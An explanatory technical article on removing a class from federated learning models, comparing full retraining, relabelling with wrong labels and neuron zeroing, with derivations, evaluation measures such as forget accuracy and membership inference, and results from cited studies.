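# Forgetting a class in federated learning: retraining, relabelling and neuron zeroing compared

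## Removing a class from a model trained by many clients

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated copy to a central server, which combines the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos and typed text on people's phones, which are useful for training but often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, recount that Google has since used the method to improve next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and that medical researchers have used it for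 a model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need.

A model trained by many clients sometimes has to forget one of the classes it recognises, such as a digit, an animal or a diagnosis. This task is part of federated unlearning, which studies how to remove the influence of particular data from a federated model after training.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ splits its data into small batches and, for every batch $b$, moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the error:

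$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages them by the rule known as FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of samples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients being averaged. A client with 600 of 1,000 samples gets a weight of 0.6. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

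Deleting a class can change a client's share of the weighting. Suppose that 500 of those 600 samples belong to one class that no other client holds, and the client deletes them. Its share falls from 600/1,000, or 0.6, to 100/500, or 0.2. The lower share applies to every class, so a model trained without the deleted samples differs from the original in more than the missing class.

### Why the server cannot simply delete the data

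A company with one central database can delete the class's rows and retrain, but a federated server can't because the training data stays with the clients. The server may not have the clients' individual updates either. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update once the server had applied it, and some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum.

A complete archive would not settle the matter either. Once the server has averaged a client's contribution into the model, every other client trains on top of it, an effect that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call knowledge permeation. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, put it into a formula. Imagine two training runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices, one on all the data and one without the data to be forgotten.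 Write $\delta_t$ for the difference between the two after $t$ rounds, so that $\delta_0 = 0$. The next round turns it into

$$\delta_{t+1} = A_t\,\delta_t + b_t$$

The term $b_t$ is the discrepancy that the unwanted data adds in round $t$, and the matrix $A_t$ describes how that round transforms the discrepancy from earlier rounds. Subtracting a client's last update removes at most the last $b_t$ and leaves the discrepancy from earlier rounds. Chen and colleagues derived the result for a variant in which client and server each run part of the network, but the argument requires little more than that each round starts where the previous one ended.

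The influence of a client's data sometimes fades with further training after the client leaves. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, tested this with 500 clients, 4% of them active in each round, and one client that left at round 50 of 100. When the clients held similar data, the final model still performed better on the departed client's training samples than a model that had never seen them. This gap closed within a few rounds when the clients held very different data. It is therefore hard to tell whether waiting will be enough if the server cannot inspect the data.

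### Two requests under one name

*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning in medical imaging, lists several reasons for removing a class: doctors have retired the label, a patient withdraws consent, or a hospital leaves the collaboration. European and Californian privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers in this field generally take that right to cover a model's dependence on the data as well as the stored records. Ng and colleagues warn that a malicious client could also ask for a class to be removed precisely because the model relies on it.

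A retired label concerns everybody, since no user should get that answer any more. A withdrawn consent concerns only certain records, and it gives no reason for the model to stop recognising the disease they show. These are different requests, and they have different definitions. Let $D_k$ be the data of client $k$, made up of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and let $c$ be the forgotten class. A federation-wide request removes

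$$D_F = \bigcup_k \{(x,y) \in D_k : y = c\}$$

that is, every client's samples of the class. A single-client request from client $j$ removes only

$$D_F = \{(x,y) \in D_j : y = c\}$$

and leaves everyone else's samples of $c$ in place. In both cases the standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on whatever remains.

The literature uses "class unlearning" for both requests. Romandini and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Chen and Shu all mean the federation-wide request. Ding, Wu and Huang (2026), in *SCALE*, mean the single-client request, and they state in their definition that the other clients have nothing to forget. *FedCARE* (2026), a method by Li, Chu and colleagues, handles the federation-wide request, although it computes its forgetting step from only one client's samples. All the remaining clients must also drop their samples of the class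 before they help to repair the model.

The criterion for success depends on whether the request covers the whole federation or a single client. After a federation-wide request, the reference model is retrained without any examples labelled $c$, so its training never rewards predicting $c$. Its forget accuracy, the share of samples of the forgotten class that it labels correctly, should therefore be close to zero. After a single-client request, the other clients still train on the class, so forget accuracy may rightly stay high. A method that drives it to zero in that case also removes contributions that the other clients never asked to withdraw.

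In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, which concerns the removal of whole clients, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend the general principle that unlearning should spare whatever the remaining data also supports. They argue that erasing it would weaken the model, especially for clients whose data resembles the departed client's, and often would not last, because training on the remaining clients' data would restore it. In their experiments, the retrained model misclassified only a small part of the departed client's samples. Chen and Shu report a similar result. When they removed one client from a federation of five hospitals that classify tissue slides, the retrained reference model still scored 78% on that client's data, against 69% on the retained data.

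A request from a single client mainly requires removing the traces of particular samples. Romandini and colleagues trained a bird classifier with and without one client whose data resembled everyone else's. Accuracy on new images barely changed (70.7% with the client and 69.4% without), but accuracy on the client's own training images was 99.5% with it and 68% without. Most of the client's effect on the model was on those training images, so a test on new images would not have shown it.

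If client $j$ is the only one that holds the class, the two definitions cover the same samples, so the requests are identical.

### Three routes

Delete-retrain removes the samples to be forgotten and trains the model again on the rest. If training restarts from fresh weights and every client with remaining data takes part, the result is the retrained reference model.

Relabelling keeps the samples of the class to be forgotten, replaces their labels with random ones from the other classes, and continues training. This gradually removes the boundary that the model had learned around the class.

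Neuron zeroing scores the model's neurons or channels (groups of neurons that detect one visual feature) by how strongly they are tied to the class, then sets the weights of those with the highest scores to zero. Further training rounds on retained data, called recovery training, may follow to repair the damage.

*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) compares three ways to remove a class, which it calls Delete-Retrain, Relabel-Poison and Neuron-Zeroing. In its benchmark, only the client that requested the removal retrains.

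### How to tell whether a class is gone

Forget accuracy is a poor measure on its own, because a ruined model can also score zero. Chen and Shu's benchmark included gradient ascent, which runs training backwards to increase the error on the unwanted data. When they removed a class from a set of blood-cell images, forget accuracy was near zero across the methods. But gradient ascent's retain accuracy, the accuracy on the classes that should be kept, was 8%, compared with 64% for the retrained reference and 65% for a pruning method (a relative of neuron zeroing).

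A high forget accuracy can also mislead. When Chen and Shu used gradient ascent to remove a whole client from a model trained on retinal scans, the model ended with a forget accuracy of 100% and a retain accuracy of 33%. A model that gives every image the same label would produce such a result if the removed client held only images of that class. Forget accuracy is informative only alongside retain accuracy, and both need to be compared with those of the retrained model. Even then, a model may have stopped predicting a class but kept the features used to recognise it. Detecting this requires other tests, such as linear probes.

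Distance from the retrained reference is a more direct measure. It can be computed between the models' weights as $\lVert \theta_u - \theta^* \rVert_2$, where $\theta_u$ belongs to the unlearned model and $\theta^*$ to the reference. It can also be computed between their predictions, usually as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Comparing predictions seems safer. McMahan and colleagues averaged two about equally good digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, and got a model far worse than either. Evidently two networks can do the same job with very different weights, so a large distance between weights need not mean that anything of the class remains.

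Membership inference tests forgetting in terms of privacy. An attacker tries to guess whether a given sample was in the training data, typically from the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on samples it has trained on. If the attacker does no better than chance on the deleted samples, a score of 0.5 on the usual scale, the attack has found no trace of them. The result depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Chen and Shu found that a standard attack, which applies one rule to all samples, stayed near chance on their unlearned models. An attack calibrated sample by sample against retrained models reached 0.57 for one method on the blood-cell images, a small leak that the standard attack had missed. For a single-client request, forget accuracy may be high both before and after unlearning, so most of the evidence of forgetting has to come from a test of this kind.

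The last measure is efficiency, which covers the time a method takes compared with full retraining, the amount of data clients must send, and the number of clients that must take part.

### Label skew and feature shift

Clients rarely hold similar data, and they can differ in two ways that matter here. Under label skew, the class proportions $P_k(y)$ vary from client to client, while $P_k(x \mid y)$, the range of appearances that a class takes, is the same everywhere. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) gives the example of a garden camera in a country where no cactus grows, which will never record an image labelled "cactus". Under feature shift, $P_k(x \mid y)$ differs between clients, even if they hold the same classes in the same proportions. For example, a zero photographed on a chalkboard looks very different from one drawn on a touchscreen or one on a scanned form.

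Experiments mostly use label skew because it is easy to produce by dividing one existing dataset among simulated clients by label. According to *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), one common method gives each client a fixed number of classes, and another draws the shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter sets how uneven they are. Real federations probably mix several kinds of difference, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) noted. Huang and colleagues object that splitting a single dataset leaves out feature shift, so they gave their clients different datasets of the same digits and objects.

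Label skew determines which clients hold the class, and therefore how close one client's removal request comes to removing it from the whole federation. Feature shift determines how well one client's examples can substitute for another's. If a bank deletes its scanned zeros while a school keeps its chalkboard zeros, the retrained reference model will still recognize zeros, but may classify the bank's poorly. The right forget accuracy then lies somewhere between zero and the original score, and finding it requires measuring the retrained model.

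## Deleting the class and retraining from scratch

When delete-retrain handles a federation-wide request, every client that holds the forgotten class $c$ deletes its samples of that class and reports its new sample count. The server uses these counts to recalculate the FedAvg weights, and a client with no samples left drops out. The server then discards the current model and every saved copy from earlier rounds, reinitializes the model with random weights, and runs all the rounds again.

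Liu and colleagues define retraining as training that starts from a model the deleted samples have not influenced. The starting model can have random weights, or it can be a public pre-trained model whose training data did not include the deleted samples.

The procedure also depends on every client deleting all its examples of the class. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) notes that a class request can affect many clients at once and that the server cannot inspect their data. If one hospital overlooks a folder of fifty images, the new model will be trained on them.

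### Exact unlearning

Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because chance determines the initial weights, the clients selected in each round and the order of the batches. A model that never saw the class is therefore one draw from a range of possible models. Exact unlearning means drawing from that same range with the same probabilities. Let $A(D)$ be the random result of training on data $D$, and let $U$ be a procedure that removes $D_F$ from a trained model. Then $U$ is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

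$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_F)\in S] = \Pr[A(D\setminus D_F)\in S]$$

Retraining from scratch satisfies this definition trivially, since it runs $A$ on $D\setminus D_F$. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the models' outputs have the same distribution. Liu and colleagues' "full consistency" is weaker still, requiring only that the unlearned and retrained models give the same predictions on a given set of samples. A model could meet that standard and still contain traces of the class that those samples don't reveal.

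Under the strict definition, nobody can confirm exactness by examining a finished model, because a single model provides almost no information about the distribution it came from. The evidence has to come from the procedure that produced the model. Exactness also concerns only the influence of the deleted data and does not make the class hard to relearn, as Chen and Shu found with their retrained models.

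### Why forget accuracy falls to zero

A classifier computes a score $z_j$ for each class $j$ and turns the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, which is small when the correct label $y$ gets a high probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[y=c]$$

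where the last term is 1 if the image's label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Each training step moves against the derivative. On an image of class $c$ the derivative is $p_c - 1$, which is negative, so the step raises the score. On any other image it is $p_c$, which is positive, so the step lowers the score. In the original training the two effects balance. After a federation-wide deletion only the second remains, on every client and in every round. Averaging the clients' models cannot reverse it.

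Forget accuracy, however, concerns images that the retrained model never trains on. The effect reaches them through the final layer, which computes $z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$ from an image's features $h$. One step on a retained image with features $h$ changes the score of another image, with features $h'$, by

$$\Delta z_c = -\eta\, p_c\,(h\cdot h' + 1)$$

In ResNets, a common family of image-recognition networks, the features that reach the final layer are never negative, so the bracket is at least 1 and the score falls for every image, including images of the lost class. The lower layers also change during training, so this explains the tendency but does not prove it for the whole network. Forget accuracy can reach zero long before $p_c$ does, because an image is misclassified as soon as one other class has a higher score.

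Guo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting Through Transforming*, removed a tenth of the classes from each of four image datasets and retrained from scratch with 20 clients. Forget accuracy was 0% every time, with or without label skew. Wang and colleagues got the same result with eight networks, and Wei and colleagues got it when they removed one class across ten clients.

### Why accuracy on the other classes can rise

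Wang and colleagues removed the last class, trucks, from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Retraining ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, lowered its accuracy on trucks from 91.50% to 0% and raised its accuracy on the other nine classes from 83.33% to 86.33%.

Removing a class makes the task easier, which can raise retain accuracy even without retraining. Suppose the original model is unchanged except that "truck" is removed from its possible outputs. Every retained image that it classified correctly stays correct, and every one that it misclassified as a truck is assigned the class with the next-highest score, which may be the right one. Retain accuracy therefore cannot fall, and it can rise by at most the share of retained images that were originally classified as trucks.

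That ceiling allows a rough check. The test set has 9,000 images of the retained classes, and the original model got about 1,500 of them wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, about 167 would be "truck", fewer than the 270 images in the three-point gain. But trucks resemble cars, so "truck" probably made up more than an even share of the errors, and the missing class may well explain most of the gain.

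On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, removing a single class raised retain accuracy from 50.01% to 57.11%, a gain of about 700 images out of 9,900. If the original model's errors were spread evenly across the classes, it would have mistaken only about 50 of those images for the removed class. Most of the gain must therefore have some other cause, perhaps that the original model had not finished training.

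Guo and colleagues found smaller and less regular changes in retain accuracy:

| Dataset | Data across clients | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Even | 87.70% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label skew | 86.14% | 85.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | Even | 75.88% | 76.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label skew | 75.65% | 77.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Even | 89.21% | 91.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Label skew | 86.59% | 87.54% |
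| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Even | 94.70% | 94.94% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Label skew | 84.40% | 86.69% |

Accuracy fell in one of the eight cases. Deletion also has drawbacks, because the deleted images may have helped train features that other classes share, and under label skew their removal changes the clients' weights in the average. The gain tends to grow with the number of classes removed. When Guo and colleagues removed three classes from evenly distributed CIFAR-10, retain accuracy rose from 89.98% to 93.09%.

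These figures cover only the retained classes. Average accuracy over the whole test set looks very different. When Balordi and colleagues removed the only client holding one handwritten digit, overall accuracy fell from 99.25% to 90.41% after retraining, which is roughly what a model scores if it always gets one of the ten digits wrong and almost everything else right.

Retraining itself changes accuracy on the retained classes, so the other methods should be compared with the retrained model rather than the original. Guo and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' pruning method on the evenly distributed clothing images. It reached 89.31%, slightly above the original model's 89.21% but two points below the retrained model. Other methods can also exceed the retrained model's accuracy. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10, training the original model further on the retained classes gave 89.82%, compared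 with 87.99% for the retrained model, but the further-trained model had forgotten far less of the deleted class.

### Where images of the lost class go

A retrained classifier still assigns one of the remaining labels to every image. Guo and colleagues looked at the internal features of a model retrained without CIFAR-10's cars. The cars had formed their own cluster in the original model, but after retraining they lay mostly among the trucks, with some among the airplanes. In the other datasets, images of the deleted class also ended up among the retained classes they most resembled.

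Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, measured this effect in centrally trained models. They fitted a simple test that used a model's "truck" score to tell trucks from the other retained classes, then applied it to pictures of cars. In models retrained without cars, 90% of the cars passed as trucks. About 75% of handwritten eights passed as threes in models retrained without eights, and about 75% of beavers passed as shrews in models retrained without beavers.

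The original model's second choices predict the direction of this shift but underestimate its strength. Suppose that the original model gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.90 for "car", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.04 for "airplane". Striking out "car" and rescaling the rest,

$$\tilde p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}$$

gives 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "airplane". Retrained models lean further towards the similar class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues approximate them with

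$$q(y\mid x) \propto \tilde p(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta s_y}$$

where $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the lost class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. If the exponential factor is four times as large for trucks as for airplanes, the split becomes 0.86 to 0.14. A likely reason is that the original model had learned to tell cars from trucks, which pushed down the "truck" score on pictures of cars. The retrained model never had to learn this.

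Two models can therefore both have a forget accuracy of zero and still make quite different mistakes. An attacker who knows how retrained models err can use the difference to recognise a model that only suppresses the class. If a federation of hospitals retires a diagnosis, the system will tend to label scans of that disease as the most similar remaining one, unless it can decline to answer.

### Continued training on the remaining data

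The simplest approximation of retraining deletes the samples and continues training from the old weights. Most authors call this fine-tuning, but terms are used inconsistently. In Balordi and colleagues' tables, "Retrained" means a model that was partly reset and then trained for one more pass over the data, while "Benchmark" means the model trained from scratch.

Continued training on the remaining data forgets class $c$ slowly because the gradient that lowers its score is proportional to $p_c$, the probability the model gives that class. In a fresh ten-class model, $p_c$ is about 0.1 on every image. A trained model may give "car" a probability of 0.001 on a picture of a frog, which makes the gradient a hundred times smaller.

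When Guo and colleagues continued training without the forgotten class, forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 52% with evenly distributed data and 17% under label skew. It was 92% and 30%, respectively, on the clothing images, and below 2% in both cases on the satellite images. The faster forgetting under label skew fits what Romandini and colleagues found for departed clients.

In *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) made the leftover influence easier to see by adding a small square to the corner of most of one client's training images and labelling those images "9". They then removed this client, one of five. After 20 more rounds of training without it, a model for handwritten digits still classified 95.7% of test images with the square as "9". On CIFAR-10, with the tenth class as the label, the figure was 48.8% after 40 rounds. Models retrained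 from scratch put about 10% of images with the square in the chosen class. The two kinds of model were almost equally accurate on ordinary images.

### Replaying stored updates

Full retraining takes a lot of work, and several methods try to reach a similar model with less. FedEraser, a method for removing a whole client, reuses client updates that the server stored every few rounds during the original training. When a client leaves, the server discards that client's updates and goes back to the initial model. For the first stored round, the remaining clients train briefly from this model to find the direction their updates would now take. The server gives the stored updates these new directions but keeps their old lengths, then averages them and applies the result. It repeats this for each later stored round, starting from the corrected model.

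The result is only an approximation, because the lengths come from a training run that the removed data had already influenced. Nguyen and colleagues warn that stored updates may still contain traces of that data. In their CIFAR-10 test, however, the approximation was close. After further training, the model responded to the square 10.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the retrained model.

A class is harder to remove this way than a client. The server can discard all of a departing client's updates, but if a remaining client holds the forgotten class, each of its updates mixes the influence of that class with that of the client's other classes. If all clients hold the class, the server has no updates to replay that are free of its influence.

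### Second-order steps

Other methods try to jump from the old weights $\theta_0$ straight to the weights that retraining would find. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the retained data at $\theta_0$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes nearby. At weights $\theta$ close to $\theta_0$ the gradient is approximately $g + H(\theta-\theta_0)$. At a minimum it is zero, which gives the Newton step

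$$\theta = \theta_0 - H^{-1}g$$

If the loss is a quadratic function with a single minimum, as in ordinary linear regression, this step reaches that minimum exactly. The loss of a deep network is not quadratic, and deleting a whole class probably moves the minimum a long way. The matrix is also very large, with about 125 trillion entries for ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, so practical methods use rough substitutes. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, which also adds random noise to the weights, and forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 19% and 29%.

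Balordi and colleagues use second derivatives to choose which weights to reset. They score each weight by the squared ratio of two curvatures, one computed on the data to be forgotten and one on all the data. They reset the highest-scoring weights to their initial random values, and the clients retrain only those weights, for one pass over the retained data. They acknowledge that the weights left in place can still pass on some influence of the deleted samples.

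Second-order information can also speed up retraining from scratch. The deleted samples do not affect the result, whatever the optimiser, as long as training starts from fresh weights and uses only retained data. Training that starts from the old weights approximates this result.

### Sharding and clustering

The remaining shortcut is exact but requires preparation before the first round of training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, credits it to SISA, short for sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation. SISA splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. Within each shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. To delete a sample, the operator retrains from the copy saved just before that sample's slice was added. The other shards' models were not trained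 on the sample, so they can stay as they are.

KNOT, which *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) lists among the exact methods, applies the same idea to clients. It groups them into clusters that train separately, so a client's departure forces only its own cluster to retrain. The clusters must stay separate, because if the server merged their weights into one model and trained every cluster further from that model, the removed data would influence all of them.

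The saving depends on the deleted samples sitting in few shards, and a class rarely does. If $m$ samples fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected number of shards that contain at least one of them is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^m\right)$$

With 20 shards, deleting one sample affects one shard, deleting 20 affects about 13, and deleting 100 affects practically all of them. A class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, so deleting it affects all 20 shards. The saved copies of the models don't help, since the first slice of each shard almost certainly contains the class. All 20 models have to start again, and retraining is faster than the original training only because there is somewhat less data.

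Label skew could change this. If only three clients hold the class and all three are in the same cluster out of five, only that cluster has to retrain. But the server would have to know which clients hold which classes before training begins, and clients may not want to reveal that. The other four models would also never have learned the class and would usually outvote the one that had, so the system would recognise the class poorly even before it was removed.

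## Training on the class with wrong labels

In relabelling, a client keeps its samples of the forgotten class and trains on them again with wrong labels. For a single-client request, the procedure is as follows:

1. The client downloads the current model.
2. For each of its samples with label $c$, it draws a new label at random from the $K-1$ other classes. The image stays the same.
3. It trains the model for a few passes over the relabelled samples, either alone or mixed with its retained samples.
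4. It returns the new weights, and the server averages them with the other clients' weights by FedAvg.
5. After enough rounds, the client deletes the relabelled samples.

For a federation-wide request, every client that holds the class does this at the same time.

Relabelling leaves the client's sample count unchanged, so its share of the average stays the same, whereas deleting records can change that share. But a client that has already erased its records cannot relabel them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limit for their own variant in *Class-wise Federated Unlearning*. A patient who has withdrawn consent may also object to a hospital training on their scans again, even to make the model forget them.

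The client can draw the wrong labels once or draw new ones on every pass through the data. If the labels are fixed, the network may memorise them image by image, particularly when there are only a few hundred images. It would then confidently misclassify the client's own images but still recognise the class in other images.

### The effect on the outputs

Let $q$ be the target distribution for an image, with a probability $q_j$ for each class $j$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, given earlier for a single correct label, becomes

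$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

A random wrong label sets $q_j$ to 1 for one of the other classes. The average target over all the labels the client could have drawn is $q_c = 0$ for the forgotten class and $q_j = 1/(K-1)$ for every other class. The average derivative is therefore $p_c$ for the forgotten class and $p_j - 1/(K-1)$ for the rest. It is zero for every class when $p_c = 0$ and the other classes share the probability equally. A network can only approach this point, since a probability of exactly zero would need an infinitely low score.

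Take four classes, with the forgotten class first, and an image on which the model's output is $p = (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01)$. The average target is $(0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333)$, so the average derivative is

$$(0.94,\ -0.303,\ -0.313,\ -0.323)$$

A step of length 1, applied directly to the scores, lowers the first score by 0.94 and raises the others by about 0.3 each. The new probabilities are $(0.82, 0.09, 0.06, 0.03)$. Further steps move them towards $(0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333)$.

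Relabelling therefore removes the class faster than continued training on the retained classes, because it trains on the images where $p_c$ is highest rather than on images where $p_c$ is already tiny.

Gradient ascent on the same images lowers the score of class $c$ in proportion to $1 - p_c$, which is only 0.06 in the example and approaches 1 as the model forgets the class. Its updates therefore grow as $p_c$ falls, whereas relabelling starts with large updates that shrink. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, which is a likely reason it so often ruins a model.

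Relabelling also leads to different predictions from retraining. Removing the forgotten class from the example and rescaling the other probabilities gives $(0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17)$, and retrained models give the most similar class an even larger share, as when they classified cars as trucks. Training on random labels removes that preference entirely.

### When other clients keep the correct label

Relabelling by one client competes with the correct labels that other clients still use. An idealised calculation shows how strong the competition is. Suppose that clients relabel a share $a$ of all samples of class $c$, that the remaining samples keep their label, and that all these images come from one distribution. An image of the class then has the label $c$ with probability $1-a$ and each other label with probability $a/(K-1)$. The best possible predictor reproduces these probabilities, so it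 still answers $c$ as long as

$$1-a > \frac{a}{K-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the best predictor still favours the original class until 90% of its samples are relabelled. With a hundred classes, the limit is 99%. If one of ten equally large clients relabels its samples in the ten-class case, the best predictor gives the class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine about 0.01. It still predicts the original class, so forget accuracy does not change.

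After a single-client request, the retrained reference would also recognise the class, but with a probability close to 1, because all the remaining labels are correct. One client's wrong labels therefore reduce the model's confidence in the class for all the other clients.

The same limit favours relabelling when the request covers the whole federation. If clients delete the class but some overlook samples, nothing in the training data contradicts the leftover labels, and a model could still learn the class from them. With relabelling in a ten-class problem, the best predictor would answer $c$ again only if the leftover samples made up more than a tenth of the class.

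Real training departs from this calculation, which assumes that training runs until it finds the best predictor and that the network memorises no individual images. The client may train for only a few rounds, and its effect then depends on its share of the average. If it changes its weights by $\Delta$ and the other clients' weights stay the same, the global model's weights change by $(n_j/n)\Delta$, which is a quarter of $\Delta$ with four equal clients and a five-hundredth with 500. Li and colleagues warn that forgetting may be slower in large federations for this reason. Huang and colleagues averaged one relabelling client with eight unchanged ones, and the model still recognised 96.5% of that client's zeros.

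Wrong labels compete less with correct ones under feature shift, when clients' images of the same class look different. If a bank relabels its scanned zeros and a school keeps the correct labels on its chalkboard zeros, the network can learn to misread only scanned zeros. The bank's request then has more effect than its share of the samples would suggest, but the network may also misread zeros for any other client with scanned forms.

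### Choosing the wrong label

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) objected to random labels for two reasons. Random labels shift the boundaries between the retained classes at random, which lowers accuracy on those classes. They also make the model far more uncertain about the forgotten samples than a model that never trained on them would be, so an attacker who sees an almost even spread of probabilities over the remaining classes can guess that someone has removed the image.

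Their alternative, Boundary Shrink, gives each image the label of the nearest wrong class. To find it, the method changes the image $x$ in the direction that most increases the original model's error:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, c; w_0)\big)$$

Here $w_0$ are the original weights and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to each pixel value. The original model classifies the altered image $x'$, and its prediction becomes the new label of the unaltered image $x$. Attacks that fool image classifiers use the same formula but need changes too small for people to notice, whereas Boundary Shrink can use a large $\epsilon$ and a single step. A picture of a car will often get the label "truck", which a retrained model would also tend to give it.

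Nearest labels also change the dilution limit. If clients give the same wrong label to more than half of the images of a certain kind, that label outweighs the correct one, however many classes there are.

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested the idea on centrally trained models. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy on test images fell from 81.2% to 5.9% with nearest labels and to 7.5% with random ones. Retain accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.1% with nearest labels and to 81.8% with random ones, compared with 85.7% after retraining. On photographs of ten celebrities, forget accuracy was 0.9% and retain accuracy 99.7% with nearest labels, compared with 2.9% and 95.1% with random ones.

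They also ran a membership inference attack and compared its success rate with the rate on a retrained model. With nearest labels, the two rates were close on both datasets. With random labels, the rate was too low on CIFAR-10 and too high on the faces. A rate that is too low is also a leak, because it means the model treats the removed samples differently from images it has never seen.

A quicker variant, Boundary Expanding, adds an output to the network for a temporary "shadow" class, trains the model to assign all forgotten samples to it, and then deletes that output. No retained class receives wrong examples, so the boundaries between retained classes should move less. This benefit did not appear in the CIFAR-10 test, where retain accuracy was 81.1%, slightly lower than with random labels. Forget accuracy was 7.0%.

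### Labels from untrained networks

Li and colleagues designed FedAF for single-client requests. They wanted labels that contain no information about the class but are easy for a network to learn. FedAF feeds each forgotten image to ten networks with random, untrained weights and averages their outputs. Untrained networks give some classes higher outputs by chance, so the method multiplies the forgotten class's entry by a factor $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 and rescales the result. For example, if the forgotten class is listed first and $\sigma$ is 0.5, an average of $(0.40, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15)$ becomes the label $(0.25, 0.25, 0.31, 0.19)$.

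To compare kinds of label, they trained models on a client's retained samples together with its relabelled ones. Accuracy on the retained classes was high with every kind, around 90% on CIFAR-10. With uniform labels or vectors of random probabilities, accuracy on the forgotten class remained considerable for most choices of that class. With labels from untrained networks, it was low for most choices, and correcting those labels with the factor $\sigma$ made it low for all of them.

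Li and colleagues conclude that uniform and random labels are hard to learn. A simpler explanation is that both still give the forgotten class an average probability of $1/K$. At the optimum, the forgotten class is then as probable as every other class, and any small remnant of the old training is enough to make the model predict it. Standard relabelling avoids this problem because it draws only from the other classes, which gives the forgotten class a probability of zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against standard relabelling.

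FedAF then trains the client's model for one pass with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \hat J(\theta - \theta_0)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the error on the new labels. The second subtracts the error on the true labels, so training is partly gradient ascent. The last term penalises changes to weights that matter for the client's original data. $\hat J$ is a compressed matrix of the gradients on that data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty comes from continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without losing old ones.

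The main experiment had four clients, one of which asked to remove a class. Li and colleagues stamped a small pattern on that client's images of the class and gave them a random wrong label during the original training. On CIFAR-10, the original model answered with the planted label 73.6% of the time when it saw the pattern. The table shows averages over the ten possible choices of class:

| Model | Planted label | Accuracy on all test images |
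|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.5% | 81.0% |
| FedAF | 1.6% | 80.4% |
| FedAF without the protective loss | 1.7% | 28.3% |

The protective loss barely affected forgetting but greatly affected everything else. But when $\lambda$ exceeded 10, accuracy on the forgotten class began to rise again, because the penalty also preserved what the model had learned about that class.

The planted pattern is a sensible test for a single-client request because it detects the influence of particular samples even if other clients still train on the class. But an artificial pattern that only one client uses is probably easier to remove than the ordinary appearance of a class. With only four clients in the experiment, the requesting client also had much more weight than it would in a large federation.

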